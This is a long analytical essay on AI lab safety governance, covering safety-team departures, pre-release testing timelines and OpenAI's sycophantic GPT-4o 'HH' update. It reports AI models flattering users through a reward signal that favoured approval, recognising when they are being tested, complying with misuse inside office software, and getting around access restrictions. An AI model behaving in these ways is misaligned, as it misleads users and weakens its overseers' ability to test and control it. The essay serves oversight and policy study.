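Weeks later OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update that it soon had to withdraw. In its May 2 account of the mistake, OpenAI acknowledged that its ongoing research on "mirroring and emotional reliance" was not yet part of its deployment process. This is about as clear a case of siloing as the public record offers. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

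OpenAI also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice in a way the company "didn't see as much even a year ago". That may well be true of how people used ChatGPT, but the argument over Replika makes it less convincing as an account of what the staff knew. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She can speak first-hand about the tests and memos of 2020, but those covered the general danger, not the particular model that OpenAI released five years later.

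OpenAI's investigators, who could look into real conversations, were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. They were not yet looking for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The safety staff therefore had data from volunteers in a trial and the product managers had return rates, but nobody knew how many users were in trouble. OpenAI showed that such a count was possible after it released GPT-5 in August 2025, when it analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people.

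Separating teams can explain why a finding never became a test, but it doesn't explain everything in this history. The staff who disagreed about Replika argued with one another in the same channels, so the difficulty was a real difference of opinion about adults' freedom. In March 2025 the warnings went straight to the chief executive, so separate teams don't explain how leaders responded to them.

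OpenAI later brought some of this divided safety work together. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, gave a talk inside the company about protecting vulnerable users, and colleagues afterwards told him about their own families and offered to help. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusions. The MIT lab found it much better in simulated mental health crises, though it still faltered when people described feeling addicted to chatbots. That October, OpenAI said that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, lifting the ban from the Replika years. Asked how this might affect users' well-being, the company said it would put the question to a newly formed council of outside experts, which had not yet given an answer when OpenAI announced the feature.

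### Which risks the labs study

The labs' publications show some of this division of labour. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It classes 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability, and finds that the companies concentrated increasingly on training models to behave well and testing them before release.

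They also searched titles and abstracts for eight areas where products already in use could do serious harm, including medicine, finance, misinformation and influence on people's behaviour. After adjusting for shared authorship, they counted 67 company papers in these areas, or 4% of the companies' output. Six of the 67 concerned behaviour, and none covered addiction or forming relationships with chatbots. Only four papers in the whole collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which are among the main product-level safeguards.

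The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety, rather than a share of their safety research. To find papers on behaviour, the researchers searched for words such as "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasive". A paper about loneliness or emotional dependence might contain none of them, so the search could have missed work like the MIT trial, which came out in the last month of the period. The figure also leaves out any research the companies did not publish.

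Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a tradition of thought about existential risk in which the model itself is the source of danger. The influence of that tradition fits the history at OpenAI, where tests of the model were far more developed than tests of what happened to its users. The role of commercial incentives is harder to establish from these numbers, because the universities, which do not sell chatbots, devoted only 6% of their papers to the same areas. That could be partly because the companies hold the records of real conversations and outside researchers mostly cannot get them.

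### How much a departure can prove

Much of what the public knows about labs' safety teams comes from people who have left them, who are not a random sample. Unhappy researchers are more likely to resign and have more to say afterwards, while satisfied ones stay and have a salary, and often company shares, as reasons to say little. Even if a dozen critics from a company with thousands of employees are all telling the truth, their accounts may not show what most of their colleagues thought.

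Legal terms have also kept some people quiet. Former employees say OpenAI used to make departing staff give up their right to criticise the company or risk losing shares worth millions of dollars. After the press reported on this in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it dropped the terms. The silence of people who left earlier is therefore weak evidence that they were content.

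The following month, current and former staff of several labs published an open letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, claiming a "right to warn" the public about advanced AI. Senator Schatz's office pointed out in a letter that OpenAI requires its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI follows such policies itself. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan asked about OpenAI's whistleblower protections and cited a discrepancy between the company's public comments and reports of its actions.

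Critics can have interests of their own, though criticizing a lab can also go against their financial interests. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares, so he stood to lose a lot if Musk won. Adler and Krueger joined the same filing. Their memories of 2020 may still be accurate, but they are no longer neutral witnesses, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be.

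A former employee's claim becomes much stronger if it has support of one of these kinds:

- a document from the time, such as a memo, a test result or a budget
- a witness who still works at the company, or who has no connection with the first one
- an admission by the company
- an effect that outsiders can see, such as a changed rule or a missing test

The account of emotional reliance at OpenAI does well by this standard because anyone can look up the 2021 ban on adult content, and the company admitted the gap in its launch process.

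Departing staff's accounts include both what they saw and what they concluded, and the two are worth separating. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what they could publish. As a researcher, he was well placed to notice this. He also had views about what Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were doing after the board crisis of November 2023, but he conceded that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes.

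Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, made a similar complaint when he left that October, writing that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research (Fortune, 2024). Brundage was fairly friendly to the company and thanked Altman for comments on a draft of his post, which makes it less likely that he was exaggerating out of anger. Two people with different attitudes to the company described the same restriction firsthand. Neither account shows that the restriction weakened a safeguard in ChatGPT.

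### Jan Leike and the promised computing power

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Computing power matters as much as salaries to a research group at an AI lab, because researchers cannot train or study large models without it. Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the team. Both left in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year period.

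Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He jointly led the team, so he would have known first-hand what it asked for and received. His judgement about the wider company's culture was partly an inference, because he could not have seen every team's work as closely. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported that he thought the company should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, in areas such as security, monitoring and the effects on society.

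Altman and Brockman answered in a joint statement, reposted as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They said there was "no proven playbook" for the path to artificial general intelligence and that they would keep doing safety research "targeting different timescales". They also said it was fine if reaching their safety standard delayed releases. Altman added that Leike was right that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", which supports the general complaint but doesn't settle the question of the computing power.

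OpenAI could say that, under the wording of its pledge, it still had three years to deliver. The pledge was more specific than most, with a number and a period, but it set no yearly schedule and gave outsiders no way to check progress. It should also have become easier to keep over time, since the promised fifth was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, and the company kept buying more. A record of the team's requests and allocations would show whether OpenAI was falling behind. OpenAI did, however, disband the team that was supposed to receive the computing power, and said it was redistributing the work across the company.

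Disbanding a safety team is not necessarily a bad sign, and may even reduce siloing if its members join product teams and have a say in releases there. But Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a less hopeful pattern at technology companies, with examples from Meta and Google. A company funds a team of idealists and listens to them for a while. Then commercial pressure grows, funding shrinks, and some of the team speak out. The company dissolves the team in a reorganisation and declares its work to be everyone's responsibility. Readers can tell the two cases apart by asking who now does each of the old team's tasks and what that person has the power to stop.

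### Rosie Campbell's testimony

OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to reduce them, including the danger that a few companies would control too much of the technology. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in federal court in May 2026 that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products during her years there, according to the Piedmont Exedra. She said the company offered the team's members a chance to find other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left.

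All of that is first-hand, but her statement that it would be difficult for OpenAI to achieve its mission "without that kind of work being done" is an expert's opinion, and it assumes that nobody else at OpenAI took the work on. She was also judging from outside the boardroom when she expressed concern that the directors who joined after November 2023 lacked the safety experience of the people they replaced. Under cross-examination, she agreed that OpenAI's commercial products needed the enormous computing power supplied by its deals with Microsoft, but said that its mission did not necessarily need it.

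Campbell's account carries more weight than a social media post because she spoke under oath and faced hostile questions. But Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, and she had joined the former employees' brief a year earlier. Musk was trying to prove that OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose, and he also owns a rival lab. Altman testified that Musk had himself wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

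The newspaper reports that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both her own team and Superalignment, but the company had already broken up Superalignment in May. The mistake may be the reporter's. OpenAI still closed two teams working on long-term risks within a single year, and it does not deny that.

### Departures from xAI and Anthropic in 2026

Two of xAI's co-founders left within days of each other in February 2026, and several engineers left at about the same time. The co-founders did not mention safety in their public farewells. People leave start-ups for many reasons, so a run of departures with no stated cause is very weak evidence about a company's safeguards.

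Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Within a month he was due to testify before the New York City Council alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

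Coxon had spent three years in pre-training research at the two labs, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model, so he is a good witness to how quickly the models were improving and how his colleagues talked about the race. He also predicts that the next systems will "hack anything" and acquire real power, but many people outside the labs have the same evidence and either share or dispute that prediction. His statement about what the companies care about most is an inference about their leaders' motives.

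Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Their agreement is more useful than another resignation would have been, because people who leave are a self-selected group and current employees take a risk by speaking. But Coxon wrote about the race as a whole and did not identify a test that Anthropic had skipped or a safeguard missing from Claude. Anthropic had given its general answer to such criticism in February, when it defended dropping its promise to pause. Even if all of Coxon's observations are correct, they don't establish whether Anthropic's products fall short of its promises.

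### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, with Korbak as the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

When news of the dismissals came out on October 1, OpenAI said that the three safety researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On October 8, the researchers published a letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. The company replied the next day that its investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted its statement that the dismissals "were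 not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI also spoke of a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details.

Each of the three describes the conduct at issue differently. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says she was told the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the mailbox for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove her access when she no longer needed it and asked them to. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that she clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

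Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. He says he kept his managers informed, believed senior leaders supported him, and removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three deny leaking a story about a less monitorable design to the news site The Information.

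The three dismissed employees know first-hand what they did and what OpenAI told them. Balesni's explanation that the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests is an inference about motive. The claim that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak is also largely an inference, since the three had already left. It is still plausible, because Wang's warning that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next" would make many employees hesitate, whether or not it is fair.

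Employers often have legal reasons to keep personnel findings private, so OpenAI's refusal to give details does not show that its case is weak. The main disagreement is over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, but Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was making up its policies for it as it went along. If they are right, staff had to guess how much they could tell an evaluator OpenAI had invited in. Siloing can also develop between a company and its outside evaluators, who depend on employees to explain what they are looking at. Employees who are unsure what they may share will probably explain less.

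In a similar dispute in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI researcher, said he was fired after sharing a document on safety and security with outside researchers, which he called "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports his further claim that a security memo he had sent to the board was a major reason. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal. Dismissed employees have an interest in describing their conduct as normal, but since people dismissed two years apart said much the same thing about sharing documents with outsiders, it seems likely that OpenAI had still not made the limits clear to everyone who needed to know them.

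Written evidence could resolve most of the 2026 dispute. The policies in force that summer would show how clear the rules were, and METR could say whether Korbak's messages went beyond what the investigation required. Wang's request to the IT department should have left a dated record. The oversight bodies that received the letter could ask for all of this, along with OpenAI's investigation report, without making it public.

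## Testing before a fixed launch date

Even a safety team with a clear job and the right to stop a release needs time to test. Suppose a lab plans to finish training a model on April 20 and launch it on June 1, which leaves six weeks for testing. It chose June 1 because it expects a rival to announce a new model on June 2. Training then runs five weeks late, but the lab has already booked a venue and promised the model to business customers, so it keeps the launch date and the testers get one week.

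Testing shrank in this example because it came last, not because anyone decided that safety mattered less. Ending the training early would have produced a worse model, and customers would have noticed a missing feature on the first day, but they can't tell when a test was skipped. The late start also gives everyone a reason to hope that any problem is minor, because if testers find a serious one on the fifth day of seven, the company has only two days to retrain the model and test it again.

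A careful company would count the testing period from when the final model is ready, and announce a launch date only afterwards. If the date were fixed, it could keep an older, fully tested version ready to release instead. OpenAI prepared such a fallback for GPT-4o, although critics often cite that launch as an example of rushed testing.

### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o on May 13, 2024 was its first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post report in the Sun Journal, some members of the safety team felt pressed to speed through the tests to meet a date that the company's leaders had set. Before testing began, OpenAI invited staff to a party in San Francisco to celebrate the model. Testers then compressed the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the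 report's three sources, who all spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation.

A representative of the Preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the tests took one week. He called that sufficient but "squeezed", and said the team's view afterwards was "Let's not do it again." He said he and company leaders had agreed in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team spent the last few weeks before the launch doing dry runs and scheduling human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

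OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Held said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, had withheld some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future.

The party looks less damning because OpenAI had a fallback and could have celebrated the launch of either version. The invitation shows that OpenAI had fixed the date, but not that it would have ignored a bad test result. Still, the fallback could protect users only if a week of testing was long enough to find a problem and the Safety Advisory Group had time to recognise it.

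GPT-4o also received more testing than that one week. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen quotes the system card, where OpenAI wrote that red-teamers had access to various snapshots of the model from early March to late June. They had about ten weeks with unfinished versions before the launch and continued testing for about six weeks while the public was using the product.

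The state of Florida gives a harsher account in its lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google planned to release an updated model that spring, and moved its own launch forward to the day before Google's. It also alleges that GPT-4o required months of testing, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who demanded more time. The state cites no source for the change of date or for Altman's decision, and makes all its claims beyond the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief". Internal messages from that spring could show whether Google's plans determined the date.

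Florida also connects the rushed launch to people who later came to harm while using GPT-4o, but that connection is harder to make. The shortened tests were for catastrophic risks, and longer ones would not have covered how the model treats a person in despair. OpenAI also released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so the model people used in 2025 differed from the one staff tested that week.

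### Testing time in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing periods. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarised the report, saying that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had only days for the newer o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one tester called this "reckless".

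OpenAI had promised to test for misuse by training its models further on custom data to see how dangerous they could become, but it had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. Some other tests used checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development, and a former technical employee called that bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

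Comparing six months with a few days is probably unfair, since a lab has to invent many tests for its first model of a kind and can reuse them for later ones. The testing periods that labs and outside testers have disclosed are more informative. miclchen compiled those below with an AI model and spot-checked the results. METR separately reported that it received its GPT-4.5 checkpoint a week before the release.

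| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
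| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR had three weeks with GPT-5 but only six or seven days with the earlier o1-preview and GPT-4.5, so these figures don't show a steady decline. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks, and most of the periods listed are far shorter. Only METR's three weeks with GPT-5 and, by its own account, with o3 and o4-mini come close. The list may not be typical of the industry, because it leaves out the many models whose testing periods nobody has disclosed.

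With more time, testers can design tests for a particular model, repeat them and fix the ones that break. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that this reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. They acknowledge that longer testing takes up the developer's staff time and can interfere with its release schedule.

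Testing also depends on the access labs provide. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it tested o3 "in a relatively short time" with only simple tools around the model, and it expected that more effort would bring out higher performance. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days where they used to get weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, pointed out that labs give this access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". However, OpenAI says it has given outside groups early checkpoints, some of its own test results and versions of its models with fewer safeguards, which help testers make good use of a short period.

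A short testing period can end without a result. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, received one version of the model on January 24 and another on January 26, ten days before the launch. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but this was weak evidence because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it might be in a test. Better experiments would have taken significant time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic candidly published Apollo's statement that the work was not evidence "for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6", but it launched the model without the result it had sought from Apollo.

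Moving up a launch date doesn't always mean that testing was rushed. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* cites a report by The Verge that the company had moved GPT-5.2 up to December 9. The model came out on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Some employees had reportedly asked for a delay, but *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reports that they wanted more time to improve the model and doesn't mention safety tests.

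Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, said the code red had helped but was not why the model came out that week. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, noted that if early customers had used the model for "several weeks", as executives said, OpenAI must have finished it before the code red. Those customers, businesses such as Shopify and Zoom, were testing the model's performance, so their weeks of use are weak evidence of how long the safety tests took.

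### How many conversations a test needs

A short test limits how many conversations testers can examine, and therefore which failures they can expect to see. The following figures are hypothetical.

Suppose a chatbot fails badly in one of every 10,000 conversations, and testers examine conversations that resemble real use. If the failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the testers need to examine roughly 3/*p* conversations, or about 30,000. If they examine only 1,000, they have about a 10% chance of seeing one. Over a billion conversations, the chatbot will fail this way about 100,000 times.

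Reading 30,000 conversations at three minutes each takes 1,500 hours, which is a week's work for about 38 people. If the readers recognise only half the failures they see, the testers need 60,000 conversations.

Testers need far fewer conversations if they know which kind is likely to produce a failure. Suppose a model fails in one of every 10,000 conversations, always when the user is in distress, and 1% of users' conversations involve distress. The failure rate in those conversations is one in 100, so testing about 300 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, but only if someone thinks to test for distress. Red-teaming works on a similar principle, since people who try to provoke a failure can find one that would rarely turn up in a random sample.

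Even large test programmes can miss rare failures. Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour used around 100,000 queries. These came from only about 750 starting instructions, so many of them explored the same situation, and Anthropic wrote the instructions to look for particular kinds of bad behaviour, not to imitate ordinary use. The audit could therefore miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations, despite the number of queries. The company said that an audit of this size was "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures".

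### More days of the same tests

OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so extra time would not have helped it catch the problem with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. In its account of the mistake, OpenAI described the tests that could block a launch as "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". Such a test might check whether the model refuses to help someone who wants to hurt other people. A sycophantic model could pass every test of this kind and still harm a user who means well, for example by encouraging an impulsive decision or feeding their anger.

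OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's Model Spec discouraged such behavior. OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health, so its testing already went beyond malicious users. But if the company had run its existing tests for six months, it would have learned more about refusals and very little about flattery.

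In a small pilot, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.6 operate a simulated computer with ordinary office programs. The model cooperated with some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations, and in one case it put instructions for making a chemical weapon into a spreadsheet. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released more than two months earlier, gave similar results in the pilot, so customers had probably been using a product with this weakness since its release.

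More time can widen the scope of testing, because people need time to invent new tests. A company that gives its testers three more weeks should ask how they will use the time. If they only repeat the usual questions, they will collect a larger sample but still miss the problems those questions don't reveal.

### When automation makes up for lost time

OpenAI's argument that automated tests are faster is a good one for harms that testers already understand. Once someone has written the questions and a program can reliably grade the answers, computers can finish in hours tests that would take people weeks. A one-week test in 2026 may well examine more conversations than a six-month test did in 2023.

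Automation can also search for new problems. In a follow-up audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran twenty AI auditors at a time, had a model read their findings and propose twenty new directions, and repeated this about fifty times. The system helped show that the model reliably refused plain requests for help making illegal drugs, but occasionally complied when the same request used scientific language. People would have struggled to run about a thousand investigations by hand before a launch.

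The argument is weaker when the graders may share the model's faults. An earlier Claude model conducted and scored Anthropic's main behavioural audit, and Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, names this growing automation as a concern. Anthropic's experience partly supports this concern. In an exercise with models it had deliberately made dangerous, the scores alone did not reliably distinguish them from models that were merely erratic, so people had to read the transcripts.

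Running more tests also helps less if the model can tell tests from real use. The UK AI Security Institute showed Claude Opus 4.6 pairs of conversations, one real and one from a test, and the model identified the test 80% of the time. The calculation above assumes that test conversations resemble real ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, that assumption fails no matter how many conversations the testers run.

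Some harms also take time to develop in people. OpenAI's trial with MIT followed people through 28 days of use, so faster computers would not have shortened it.

### When a limited release finds more than a test

The other common defence of short testing is that a lab learns more from real use. METR, which has no product to sell, agrees that testing before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". The flattering update also supports this argument, because OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday and by Sunday staff could see from users' reactions that something was wrong. But by then the update had gone to ChatGPT's users generally, exposing them to the risk while OpenAI was still learning about it.

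OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a better example. The company gave some staff access to a model that can work by itself for very long periods, and monitored it. The model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not caught, such as getting around restrictions on its access to the outside world. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. Running the old tests for longer would probably not have caught these problems, because OpenAI had designed those tests for models that give up sooner.

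This worked because few people had access, somebody was watching for the right kind of failure, and OpenAI could switch the model off. Even so, the model submitted some of its work to a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but others had already seen it and used the method. The work was harmless, but if it had contained dangerous information, OpenAI could not have taken it back.

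Altman defended learning from releases in April 2025, saying that OpenAI deploys its systems "while the stakes are relatively low". The Florida Attorney General responds in the complaint that the stakes are not low. Whether a company can safely learn this way depends largely on the type of harm. It can reverse an irritating change of tone within a day, but it may not notice for months that some users are becoming dependent on the product. A week-long limited release won't reveal that dependence.

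For the most capable models, even a small internal release may be too late to start testing. After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during safety testing, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wrote that a misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already", Axios reported. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to take place during training. That would relieve the pressure of the launch date, but testers would have to repeat the important tests on the finished model.

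*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. A lab would file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, and could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The law would set the minimum, starting at ten days and possibly rising to 90. If training ran late, all later steps would be delayed too, so testers would have the same amount of time. However, the rule would not specify what testers should look for. OpenAI could have waited ten days in April 2025 and still released the flattering model.

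## Deciding whether to launch

A failed test stops a release only if someone with the power to block the release acts on the result. To judge how a company decides whether to launch, an outsider needs to know who has that power, what evidence they would accept, and who can overrule them.

OpenAI has answered these questions most fully for catastrophic risks. Its Safety Advisory Group receives a scorecard of a model's risks and advises the company's leaders, according to the Sun Journal report on GPT-4o. The leaders can reject that advice, so the group cannot stop a launch. In early 2025, OpenAI reviewed a chatbot's personality less formally. It later wrote that its process for reviewing general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its process for the dangers it tracks.

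Before testing begins, a careful company would decide which results would stop the launch. If an experienced tester objected, the company would delay the release until someone had investigated, and anyone who overruled the tester would have to give their reasons under their own name. Ideally, that person's performance targets would not depend on how many people use the product.

### The update called HH

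In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the work. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions, each trained slightly differently, to improve the model's abilities in science and coding, as well as vaguer traits such as intuition.

One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, which OpenAI used to help score the model's answers during reinforcement learning. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like replies that agree with them, so the signal could reward flattery as well as quality. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy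 in check.

Changes that look harmless separately can together make training favor flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. Raising their share to 30% leaves it ahead, by 7.1 to 6.9. A second change of the same size brings the share to 40%, and the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. Training then makes flattery more likely, although engineers who tried each change alone would have seen the honest reply score higher both times.

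OpenAI narrowed the candidate versions to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then A/B tested those on some of its users. Users preferred the replies from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

This evidence was weaker than it looked because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged it largely by users' approval, so a model that had learned to flatter would probably do well. Users' preference for HH in the A/B test did not show that HH was good for them.

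HH also had to go through a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going, and it validated users in over-the-top language.

OpenAI has described the choice it then faced as whether to withhold an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It decided to launch because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". This framing put the burden of proof on the testers, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that they could have used to meet it. The company could have held HH back while it wrote one. The delay would probably have done OpenAI little harm, since it expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance. These facts also make a fixed launch date a weaker explanation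 for this decision than for the hurried testing of the original GPT-4o.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) cites a more worrying exchange, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

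By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH and restore the previous version, GG. On Monday teams met and concluded that they had given too much weight in training to the exchanges users liked.

GG, which OpenAI had released in late March, was also too flattering. It was one of the recent updates that Altman acknowledged had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not roll back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The company told the public that users now had a version with "more balanced responses", which was true compared with HH. But OpenAI had again accepted a flaw it had no good way to measure in order to keep measurable gains.

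### What the testers had noticed

OpenAI and its employees give different accounts of how clearly anyone had identified the problem before the release. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". It said some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. According to the Times, this happened before the decision to launch.

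Both accounts could be accurate. Staff might have discussed sycophancy in the channel without writing the word in a formal test report, and OpenAI admits it had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. But OpenAI's account probably suggests to readers that the testers had only a vague feeling, while the employees' account suggests that they had correctly named the fault. The employees may want people to know that their team was right. The date of the channel's first message and whatever summary of the objections reached the decision-makers would settle most of this.

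The remedy depends on whether anyone recognised the sycophancy before launch. If nobody did, OpenAI mainly needed a better test. If the team recognised it but lost the argument, the team also needed the power to delay a release. Even in OpenAI's version, the company knew that experienced testers were uneasy and launched anyway.

Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the decision. OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout, and Georgetown Law lists who authorised the release as an open question. Its brief also connects the update to the loss of many safety researchers in the year before. But those researchers worked on controlling far more advanced AI and would not normally have checked ChatGPT's tone, though their loss may have affected other decisions. The team responsible for checking tone was still in place and objected to the release.

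### Why a measured gain beats an unmeasured harm

Companies can easily make this mistake even if everyone involved cares about users, because an A/B test is much better at detecting small, common benefits than serious, rare harms. The figures below are hypothetical.

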